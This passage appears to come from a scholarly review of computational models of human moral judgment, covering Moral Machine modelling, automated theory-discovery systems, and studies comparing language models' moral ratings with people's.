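A person also had to look at the residuals and decide what they had in common. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because networks sometimes rely on accidental patterns in their training data. They cite networks meant to diagnose disease from medical images that had picked up information about which hospital the images came from. But more than one description can fit the same residuals. Agrawal and colleagues call the bonus for humans a deontological principle, a rule that holds whatever the consequences. A group gets the same bonus whether it contains one human or five, so the result could also mean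 that people notice what kind of creature is at risk and pay less attention to how many there are.

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Before the last round, the readable model was only 0.4 points less accurate than the network, yet on one dilemma it predicted 56% where the network predicted 28%. Accuracy depends only on which option a model gives the higher probability, so forecasts of 51% and 95% for the same option score the same.

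Models that make similar predictions may also reach them by different steps, which is the underdetermination problem again. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on another part of the Moral Machine data. It reached 77% accuracy. Their analysis suggested that its first layer handled whether someone was a criminal, while the difference between humans and animals emerged mainly in the second. A simple weighted sum of the characters matched the transformer's choices about 92% of the time. So a sum, a set of principles and a two-stage network all predict people's choices about equally well, and these scores don't show which of them, if any, resembles how people decide.

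### What forced choices leave out

The Moral Machine makes visitors choose who dies, even if they think a car should never take age or sex into account. It also records the same answer for a slight preference as for a strong conviction. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, makes a similar criticism of sacrificial dilemmas in general. These dilemmas "often compress conflict into a yes/no format" and hide finer trade-offs, while real decisions also depend on time pressure, institutions and how vivid the stakes are.

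The answers also vary with who is asked and how. In the Moral Machine data, between 37% and 56% of visitors saved a criminal rather than a dog, compared with between 63% and 78% of participants in the follow-up experiment by Agrawal and colleagues. But criminals fared worse than other people in both. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies, with more than 12,000 decisions, on how the participant's perspective and way of deciding affect such choices. A model fitted to data from one website may therefore be a better guide to which factors matter than to how much they matter.

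Choosing the lesser evil is also only one kind of moral judgment. Someone can choose to save a girl over an old man and still think that saving the man would have been no more wrong. The data contain no ratings of wrongness or blame, so they can't be used to test theories about those judgments directly.

### Modelling individuals

Agrawal and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everybody, so their model cannot show whether everyone slightly favours the young or half the people strongly favour them and the rest do not care. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, had already modelled individuals with data from the same website. They built on the Bayesian account of how children learn whose welfare matters.

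Kim and colleagues first converted the characters and circumstances into 18 features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. A person's weights on these features give each outcome a value. The model then converts the difference between the two values into a probability of swerving, using the same curve as Agrawal and colleagues' models.

Each visitor typically judged only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. The model therefore treats each person's weights as variations on those of a group, such as a country:

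wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, w_group is the group's average, and Σ describes how much people's weights differ and which weights vary together. If people who value infants highly usually also value pregnant women highly, one choice about an infant helps the model estimate both of that person's weights.

In a test, the model learned from each person's first eight choices and predicted the last five. Its accuracy improved as the researchers increased the group from 4 people to 128. A version that treated people as unrelated did not improve, because it could not use other people's choices to predict a given person's. This approach deals with individual differences far better than a single average does. But Kim and colleagues chose all 18 features in advance, and the model can only add their effects together, so it cannot represent breaking the law as counting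 less against a child.

Kim and colleagues also looked at the response times the website had recorded. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people tended to take longer when the model put the probability of swerving close to 50%. They regard this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas. It is useful support, since the model had not learned from response times, but any model that correctly identifies the difficult dilemmas would predict the same result, whatever steps it used. This is because people are slower at close comparisons of many kinds, as the students in Zurich were when they compared the sizes of pictures.

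### Letting a language model prepare the inputs

Most moral situations, unlike the Moral Machine's dilemmas, don't come as lists of characters. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum use a language model to extract the morally relevant features from a story, and a hand-written model to calculate a verdict from them. Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic because a neural network handles the language and explicit rules handle the rest.

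For example, a language model could extract from the fishing hook story how many people want the hook and how many the lake can support, and the universalisation formula could then predict the moral judgment from those numbers. The researcher wouldn't have to enter the numbers by hand, and could still inspect every step after the model reads the story.

Kwon and colleagues tested their system on MoralExceptQA, a set of stories about when people think it acceptable to break a rule. Its accuracy was 18 points higher than the previous best result, and its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 20 points higher. They also changed the features in the stories one at a time and collected the language model's own verdicts, to check that the features it had identified as important affected those verdicts.

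That check covers only the language model, however, and people may respond to different features. The reading may also already contain a moral judgment. In human experiments, moral disapproval can affect whether people call an act intentional. A language model may have absorbed the same habit from its training text, in which case the hand-written part would treat a partly moral answer as a fact. Researchers could test for this by asking people and the language model to describe the same events, and comparing the descriptions before anyone gives a verdict.

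### Programs that write the theories

The slow step in Agrawal and colleagues' loop was a person studying residuals and thinking of a principle. They named automating this step as a goal for future work, and *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) pursues this goal. Researchers can also avoid collecting millions of choices for each new task by using a language model trained on human behaviour as the reference, as in *Centaur* (2024).

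Other programs write whole models. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025), a system called GeCCo gives a language model the instructions for a task, some participants' data and a template. The language model writes several candidate theories as short computer programs. GeCCo fits them to the data, reports back how well they predicted, and prompts it for better ones. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, which is closer to Scientific Regret Minimization. SPICE trains a network to predict behaviour and then searches for a short set of equations that reproduces what the network learned. Researchers don't have to name the missing principle themselves, but they still have to work out what the equations mean.

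GeCCo's automatic search lets the language model write the code that scores a theory's fit, so a program with a mathematical mistake can get an excellent score. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds checks that reject invalid models before comparing the rest.

Two systems from June 2026 also run the experiments. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that starts with two rival theories and designs an experiment for which they predict different results. It recruits people online, compares their choices with each theory's predictions, and rewrites the weaker theory. The participants chose between products that several experts had rated. After five rounds, AutoCog had produced a theory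 in which an extra rating point matters less when the rating is already high.

The researchers then tested this theory on new participants with predictions registered in advance. When one product had a one-point advantage low on the scale and the other had one high on the scale, people chose the first 58% of the time. Another predicted effect was smaller, at 2.9 percentage points, and was significant only in a one-sided test. AutoCog also recovered some deliberately odd strategies from simulated choices, which suggests that it was not merely repeating theories from its training text. But the system does not check that a theory's code matches its written description. This would be a serious weakness in moral psychology, where a variable called "intent" could measure something else.

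The second system, Auto-Psych, runs a similar cycle. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) applies Auto-Psych to three standard tasks, including judgments of whether a sequence looks random.

An automated search can also find more than one theory that fits the same data. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people must infer how one coloured grid turns into another. For each puzzle, they took a program that gives the right answer and had a language model edit a few lines until the program gave a particular person's wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the wrong answers they tried to explain. The edited programs were usually shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that people had settled for simpler rules. But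 for a typical error, the method found two different programs that both reproduced the person's answer exactly.

The method also requires a correct program to edit, and there is no ground truth for moral judgment on which to base one. Researchers could instead start from a theory, such as Mikhail's rules for battery, and look for the smallest changes that reproduce each person's verdicts, but the result would depend on the theory they started with.

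The table summarises what each method automates and which human data researchers have tried it on.

| Method | What it automates | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic model | Turning stories into variables | Moral verdicts on breaking rules |
| GeCCo | Writing and revising theories | Decisions, learning, planning, working memory |
| SPICE | Turning a network into equations | Learning from rewards |
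| AutoCog | Theories and experiments | Choices between rated products |
| Auto-Psych | Theories and experiments | Randomness, reference games, the number game |
| Program editing | Explaining individual errors | Grid puzzles |

Only the neuro-symbolic model has been tested on moral judgments, and in that test people had already written the theory. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that automated searches can produce different programs that behave indistinguishably. They suggest requiring a program to predict brain recordings as well as choices. They also expect researchers to keep deciding which questions are worth asking and what counts as an explanation. The brain-recording requirement is harder to apply to moral judgment than to learning from rewards, where scientists already know of brain signals that correspond to variables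 in the models.

The Moral Machine would be a convenient first test for these programs because its dilemmas are already short lists of numbers. But current language models were probably trained on the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, so a program with the same principles might only reproduce the paper's findings. New data would avoid this problem. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which researchers plan to collect people's decisions in hundreds of detailed moral dilemmas, along with audio journals and questionnaires about their values. They intend to infer an "algorithmic moral grammar" for each person, using a method that learns programs from examples, and then check whether language models follow similar algorithms.

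## Comparing the verdicts of language models with people's

Researchers can also ask a language model directly for moral verdicts and check whether they agree with people's. Liwei Jiang and others released an early example, Delphi, in 2021. They trained a language model on a large set of human verdicts about short descriptions of acts, hoping that it would give human-like verdicts on new ones. Because Delphi learned from verdicts, its successes could not show whether a model can learn people's moral views from ordinary text.

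### A correlation of 0.95

Two years later, GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, outperformed Delphi. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave it scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed it 16 examples and then had it rate 464 others on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. For one of the five datasets, they also looked at men, women and different age groups separately, and the correlation stayed above 0.93.

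Dillion and colleagues had doubted that a language model could match people's moral judgments, and they called the result "just one anecdote". They checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios, which is one form of the training-text problem. They suggested that the model may do well because moral judgments depend heavily on a few conspicuous features of a story that it can easily detect, such as an agent who acts intentionally, some damage and a vulnerable victim. Some of its mistakes fit this explanation. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. In both cases two moral considerations conflict. These failures matter because psychologists have learned much of what they know about moral judgment from such conflicts, including the footbridge case.

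A mixture of very good and very bad acts also makes a high correlation easy to achieve. Suppose people's ratings of the good acts in a test average 2.5 and their ratings of the bad acts average −2.5. There are equally many of each, and within each group the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. A crude model returns 1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one. Its correlation with people is

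2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.8²) = 0.95

although it can't tell a lie from a murder. Dillion and colleagues used a continuous scale because they wanted to capture such differences of degree, and GPT-3.5 may well have captured many of them. But a single correlation over all 464 scenarios can't show how well it did. The correlation among the bad acts alone would be more informative.

### High correlation, different ratings

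In 2025 Matthew Grizzard and others compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from GPT-3.5 and a later model, GPT-4o (Ohio State University, *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, 2026). The predictions were almost perfectly correlated with people's ratings, but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine distinct scores and the other only 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

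Both findings can be true because a correlation measures only how closely two sets of numbers follow a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. The invented ratings below, on a scale from −4 to 4, illustrate this.

| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a stranger | −3.2 | −4 |
| Spreading a false rumour | −2.5 | −4 |
| Jumping a queue | −1.8 | −3 |
| Rearranging a bookshelf | 0.2 | 1 |
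| Holding a door open | 1.9 | 4 |
| Donating blood | 2.6 | 4 |

The model's ratings have a correlation of 0.99 with people's. But its rating of every act differs from people's, by 1.3 points on average, and it rates robbery and a false rumour as equally bad, although people do not.

Part of the difference between 57 values and nine may come from averaging. The average of hundreds of ratings can fall almost anywhere on the scale, while a single answer tends to be a round number. But averaging wouldn't explain why the models gave identical scores to situations that people judged very differently.

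Many psychology experiments depend on small differences. But a model could rate Mikhail's two loop cases identically and still correlate almost as well with people's ratings across 60 varied situations.

### Changing a few words

Also in 2025, Sarah Schröder and others asked whether language models respond to the meaning of a scenario or mainly to its wording. They took 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 study and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning greatly. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. A final sample of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 to 4. The researchers told both the participants and the models that some of the behaviour would seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors.

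One of the four models was Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. If any model could stand in for a human participant, Centaur should have been a good candidate.

| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
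|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.6 to −1.35 when the prisoners were guilty, while GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. Centaur did no better than the model its developers started from, so its extra training did not seem to help here. Schröder's team concluded that language models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, and advised psychologists not to use them as participants.

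The fall in the correlations probably exaggerates the problem. People's ratings of the reworded acts varied less, and errors of a given size lower a correlation more when the ratings being predicted vary less. The last column of the table doesn't have this weakness, and it shows that every model reacted much less to the rewording than people did.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that many of the reworded scenarios hardly made sense. In one, a person rescued a tree from an injured kitten. In another, someone closed a lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in. Dillion and colleagues wrote their own variations on 72 of the 2023 scenarios, changing how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, and whether the agent acted intentionally. A sample of 727 people, matched to the US population in age, gender and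 ethnicity, rated the resulting 144 scenarios.

Ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with people's ratings on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results also support Grizzard's warning about correlations. GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, 0.97, but Qwen made smaller errors. Qwen's typical error, measured as the root mean squared error, was about 0.75 points, while GPT-5's was about 1 point. Dillion and colleagues point out that no model should have to match people exactly, since even the averages from two halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points, but the models' errors were well above that.

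Dillion and colleagues then had people rate how confusing each scenario was. The reworded scenarios from Schröder's team averaged 2.7, compared with 1.6 for those from Dillion's team. The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the Schröder team's reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues therefore attribute most of the models' poor performance to unstable human ratings of confusing stories.

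The reply is only partly convincing. With 30 pairs of scenarios, the estimate of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 1.08, so the adjusted gap could be zero or as large as the original one. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that a question is bad, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge. People disagreed strongly about the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners, although its wording is clear. In another clear pair, the original scenario described a runner who took a shortcut in a marathon in order to win, and the changed version described one who ran on the course in order to win. People rated the honest runner 1.2 on average, while GPT-4o-mini gave a rating of −3.9, slightly worse than its score for the cheat.

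The two sets of scenarios also test different things. Schröder's team changed the meaning but kept nearly all the words, so a model that relied on wording would make mistakes. Dillion and colleagues changed the wording along with the meaning, so such a model could use the new words as cues. A better test would combine the small edits of the first set with the clarity of the second. GPT-5 could help prepare it, because its predictions of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at 0.81 with their ratings.

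The newest model in any of these comparisons was an August 2025 version of GPT-5. Later models may or may not do better. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation of models. The study covered human behaviour in general, so it is only indirect evidence about moral ratings.

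### The spread of opinion

A model can match the average rating and still miss how much people disagree. If half of a group rates an act −3 and the other half rates it 3, the average is 0, a rating nobody gave. Researchers have usually looked for this disagreement in a model by asking it the same question many times and treating each answer as a different person's. These answers tend to vary much less than people's. Dillion and colleagues warned in 2023 that a language model can act as only a single participant.

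In 2026 they compared this method, using 500 answers per question, with asking the model directly how people's ratings would be spread. In one version, the model estimated what share of people would choose each rating from −4 to 4. In another, it estimated the average and standard deviation, from which the researchers constructed a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. Because a bell curve has one peak and can't represent a group split into two camps, a longer version let the model describe a second peak. The researchers also tried averaging the estimated shares with the bell curve.

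One of their measures of error was the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose rating i, and qᵢ is the share according to the model. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A model that always answered 0 about the divided group would have a D of 1, even though its average was exactly right.

Asking a model directly generally worked better than asking it repeatedly, although the best form of direct question depended on the model. GPT-5 did well at estimating the shares, whereas Qwen produced usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better when it estimated averages and standard deviations. Even GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at only 0.53 with the real figures.

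Dillion and colleagues found a similar advantage for direct questions in a survey of attitudes to family and gender roles in 32 countries. They also tried to predict individuals' answers by giving a version of Llama the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 16,000 respondents and asking it to answer as each of them would. Its answers correlated with the respondents' own at 0.28, so the model accounted for about 8% of the variation.

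Estimating what share of people will condemn an act is a different task from judging the act. A pollster may know that 40% of the public will condemn something without having a view of it or knowing how any of those people reached their verdict. A language model that forecasts disagreement better is more useful as a predictor, but its forecasts are even weaker evidence about the steps in one person's mind than a matching verdict would be.

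The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Dillion and colleagues asked the three GPT models to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were in each moral rating. A well-calibrated model's errors should shrink as its confidence rises. GPT-3.5 showed this pattern weakly, with a correlation of −0.21 between confidence and error. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.20, and GPT-5's correlation was close to zero.

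GPT-5 tended to report lower confidence about scenarios on which people disagreed, with a correlation of −0.44. Its confidence also helped predict how accurately it would estimate the shares. But researchers could not isolate the trustworthy moral ratings by discarding those with low confidence.

### Whose judgments the models match

Most of these comparisons used American participants, and the agreement is weaker elsewhere. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate how an average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (merit and fair rewards), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people.

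*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The researchers treated each country's six average scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the model's overall error as the distance between its point and people's. The error was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. An earlier version of the work, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, found that GPT models overestimated care in particular and underestimated purity.

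The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations, so asking in English does not explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared when they used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The main survey was online, so its respondents may have been more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If their values were also closer to Western ones, the models' real errors would be larger than the study suggests.

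The pattern is less clear in the survey of family attitudes. GPT-4.1 made some of its smallest errors for the United States and Italy, but some of its largest for Denmark and France. Llama fit India and South Africa best. But the survey included only Israel from the Middle East and only South Africa from sub-Saharan Africa, so it is a weak test of the regions where Zewail and colleagues found the greatest distances.

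A model and a person whose verdicts differ in this way might still use the same procedure, because the model could be using the right steps with the wrong weights. But the mismatch limits whose judgments the model could help explain. Dillion and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models can't represent the judgments of people whose cultures are missing from their training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania.

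### Agreement from word associations alone

A far simpler model can achieve some agreement with people without representing an agent, an intention or a cause. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral Association Graph*, used data from a game in which people see a word and reply with the first words that come to mind. Someone who sees "cigarette", for instance, might reply "nicotine" or "gross". The model's score for a word c is the share of replies that appear on a list of 1,705 moral words:

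score(c) = replies to c that are on the list / all replies to c

If 15 out of 100 replies to "cigarette" were on the list, the word's score would be 0.15. The model needs no training and has no adjustable numbers. It measures how morally relevant something is but does not distinguish right from wrong, so "murder" and "charity" could both have high scores.

Ramezani and Xu compared these scores with answers to the World Values Survey in the United States, the Netherlands, Argentina and Uruguay. The survey asks for people's views on issues such as abortion, and the researchers measured how far the answers were from neutral in either direction. The word-association model predicted this distance better than every other model except GPT-4, including GPT-3.5.

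They also averaged the scores of the words in each sentence to test whether the model could pick out moral content. The table shows how well these averages correlated with labels from human annotators. The "word proximity" model is an older type that learns which words appear near one another in text.

| Model | Reddit posts | Tweets | Short statements of social rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
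| Word proximity | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

When Ramezani and Xu replaced the moral words with a list of 626 emotion words, the correlations fell to 0.26, 0.11 and 0.07. The model's success therefore depends on specifically moral associations, not just emotional ones.

These correlations are far below 0.95 and concern moral relevance rather than verdicts, so they don't show that associations alone could produce the agreement that Dillion and colleagues found. The model also gets its moral knowledge from people, since a reply such as "gross" already expresses a reaction to cigarettes. But any system that has learned which words people connect with wrongdoing will probably agree with them to some extent. Researchers need to know how well such a system would do on the same scenarios before they treat a high correlation as evidence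 of reasoning. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) points out that a model could rank people's characters as humans do while attributing different motives to them, so researchers also need to look beyond the verdicts.

Word associations may still be part of how people judge, because the snap judgments of single words that Malle describes leave little time for working out causes and intentions. Associations are not enough for whole sentences, because a model that averages over words ignores their order. "Rescued an injured kitten from a tree" and "rescued a tree from an injured kitten" contain the same words, so the model would give them the same score.

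In the experiment by Schröder's team, people gave an average rating of 3.05 for rescuing the kitten and 0.8 for rescuing the tree. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.78 and 3.61, which is roughly what one would expect if it were responding mainly to the words. The sentence about the tree is odd, and people disagreed widely about it, but they understood it well enough to change their ratings. An odd sentence can therefore still help to distinguish a model that follows what happened in a story from one that recognises its vocabulary.

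## Comparing what sways language models with what sways people

An average score for agreement can hide whether a model responds to the same features of a story as people do. To find out, researchers change one factor at a time, such as whether a death is a means or a side effect, and measure how far the change moves each set of verdicts:

effect of a factor = share of "yes" answers with it − share of "yes" answers without it

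Suppose people call a harmful act permissible 70% of the time when the harm is a side effect and 50% of the time when it is a means to an end. A model that calls the act permissible 60% of the time in both cases matches people's average, but the distinction has no effect on its answers. The model therefore does not follow whatever steps make the distinction matter to people.

### Two early tests

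In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and others introduced MoralExceptQA, the stories about rule-breaking on which Kwon and colleagues later tested their neuro-symbolic system. The stories cover three social norms, including the rule against cutting in line, and vary the circumstances that might justify an exception. The team also devised MoralCoT, a prompting method in which a language model answers several questions based on theories from moral psychology before it judges a case. MoralCoT predicted people's judgments better than seven existing models, by 6.2% on the F1 score.

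The improvement shows that such questions help a 2022 model predict verdicts. It is only weak evidence that people ask themselves the same questions, because writing out any sensible intermediate steps can improve a model's answers. A fairer test would compare MoralCoT with an equally long list of questions from a rival theory.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes its stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Twenty supplied 144 stories about what caused an event, and the other four supplied 62 moral stories. The researchers collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story, and two experts labelled the factors it contained. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the first versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023.

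| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect, not a means | More lenient | No clear difference in any model |
| Agent uses personal force, such as a push | Harsher | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people |
| Harm would have happened anyway | More lenient | ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 much more lenient than other models |
| Act also saves the agent | More lenient | Claude more lenient, ChatGPT and GPT-4 harsher |

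A fifth factor, whether the agent acts on the source of the danger or on its potential victims, gave no clear result for models such as GPT-4.

The first row matters most because the distinction between means and side effects is central to Mikhail's grammar and to much of the research on trolley cases. The models may have detected the distinction without it affecting their judgments. When Nie and colleagues showed an early GPT-3.5 model a few examples and asked it to label the factors in the moral stories, its labels were correct 71% of the time.

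Sixty-two stories are too few for firm conclusions about five factors. The method compares the average answer for all stories with a factor to the average for all stories without it, so it does not hold the other factors constant. If most stories with a push also used the victim's death as a means, part of the effect of using the death as a means would appear to come from the push. Overall agreement with people was also poor. The best model, GPT-4, matched their "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" verdict on 42% of the moral stories. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, because people were divided on 29 of the 62.

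*A moral Turing test*, a newer study, reports that two versions of GPT-3.5, like people, accepted sacrifices more readily in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as the switch case, than in "personal" ones, such as the footbridge case. Neither version showed the human response to personal force in the stories that Nie and colleagues collected. The newer study used Greene's well-known dilemmas, so the models may have learned the answers from their training text. As Mikhail pointed out, the personal dilemmas also differ from the impersonal ones in much more than physical force.

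### Action, inaction and the word "no"

People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, and language models seem to do so even more. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when a dilemma set self-interest against the common good. When the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, they usually endorsed doing nothing. The models named in the 2024 preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, are GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which date from 2023 and 2024.

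A second study, with 474 people, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining.

The two biases are easy to confuse, because "no" usually means inaction. Let p be the share of the time a model would favour acting if the wording had no influence, and let b be the pull towards "no". Then

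"yes" to "Should I act?" = p − b

"yes" to "Should I refrain?" = (1 − p) − b

Suppose a model says "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and to the second 20% of the time. The first result suggests that it favours acting 30% of the time, and the second suggests 80%. The average, 55%, removes the effect of the wording. A researcher who asked only the first question would report a strong preference for inaction in a model that slightly favours acting. A constant bias towards "no" distorts Nie and colleagues' comparisons less, because it lowers the "yes" answers with and without a factor by the same amount and so cancels out.

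A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in the models' responses to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the human participants showed neither bias.

Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. The mismatch is therefore less informative about what a system can learn from human writing, and psychologists studying that question would do better to test a model before this training.

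Changing the labels on the options can change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models responded differently when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld, which is a strong conclusion but reasonable for studies that used a single format. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by varying the labels, order and wording and averaging the results. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* instead gave ChatGPT and Claude exactly the questions people had answered, and looked for effects of order and labels separately. Even with identical questions, the comparison is unfair if the wording affects only the models or only the people.

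### Raising the stakes

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to break a rule when more is at stake. They also gave the same two dilemmas to Mixtral-8x7B and the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each model answered every question 50 times. The table shows how average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed from low stakes to high. It omits GPT-3.5, which often failed the comprehension questions or refused to give a rating.

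| Judgment | People | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first | 5.6 to 4.0 | 7.0 to 6.5 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 to 5.4 | 3.4 to 4.8 | 6.5 to 6.3 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 to 5.9 | 7.0 to 7.0 | 5.0 to 5.0 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 to 5.3 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 3.5 to 5.1 |

Three of GPT-4's four ratings moved in the same direction as people's. But when Wu and colleagues asked who the doctor should treat first, GPT-4 always named the first patient in line, however high the stakes, while people named a sicker patient more often when the stakes were high. The models also differed from people on how much of the money Hank should share. GPT-4 usually suggested a small payment that would cover the damage, and Mixtral almost always suggested nothing. Neither showed the even split that Wu and colleagues regard as a sign of bargaining.

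Resource-rational contractualism can't explain GPT-4's ratings in the way it explains people's. According to the theory, people follow rules at low stakes to save effort. But GPT-4 had to answer with a single number, and a language model does about the same amount of calculation for each fragment of text whether the stakes are $50,000 or $5 million. So a judge can become more willing to break a rule as the stakes rise without switching to a method that takes more effort. GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from people who do switch, but its ratings strengthen the case for testing the theory with time limits rather than with verdicts alone.

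### Same verdict on a whistleblower, different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher, September 2026) extends these comparisons from verdicts to the beliefs that accompany them. It uses a story about a doctor, Schmitt, who bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper.

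Whistleblowing suits this purpose because people can approve of it and still be suspicious of the whistleblower. In an earlier study by Franziska Brotzeller and others, each participant read one version of the story and rated Bauer on 16 character traits and four possible motives: duty, helping others, self-interest, and hostility (a wish to harm a colleague). One sample of 125 people read that the fraud had just happened in their own team, while another of 742 read that they had heard about it some time later.

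Wu and Dreher collected ratings on the same six-point scale from five models released in 2024 and 2025. They had each model answer as 200 invented respondents for every version of the story, with ages, genders and student status chosen to resemble the human samples. The table shows how average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, in the version that the smaller human sample read.

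| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

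People and models all rated Bauer more favorably for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, and rated reporting as motivated more by duty and less by self-interest. Every model also gave Bauer higher ratings for wanting to help others, while people's average did not change. Three of the models rated reporting as less hostile than silence, the opposite of how people rated it.

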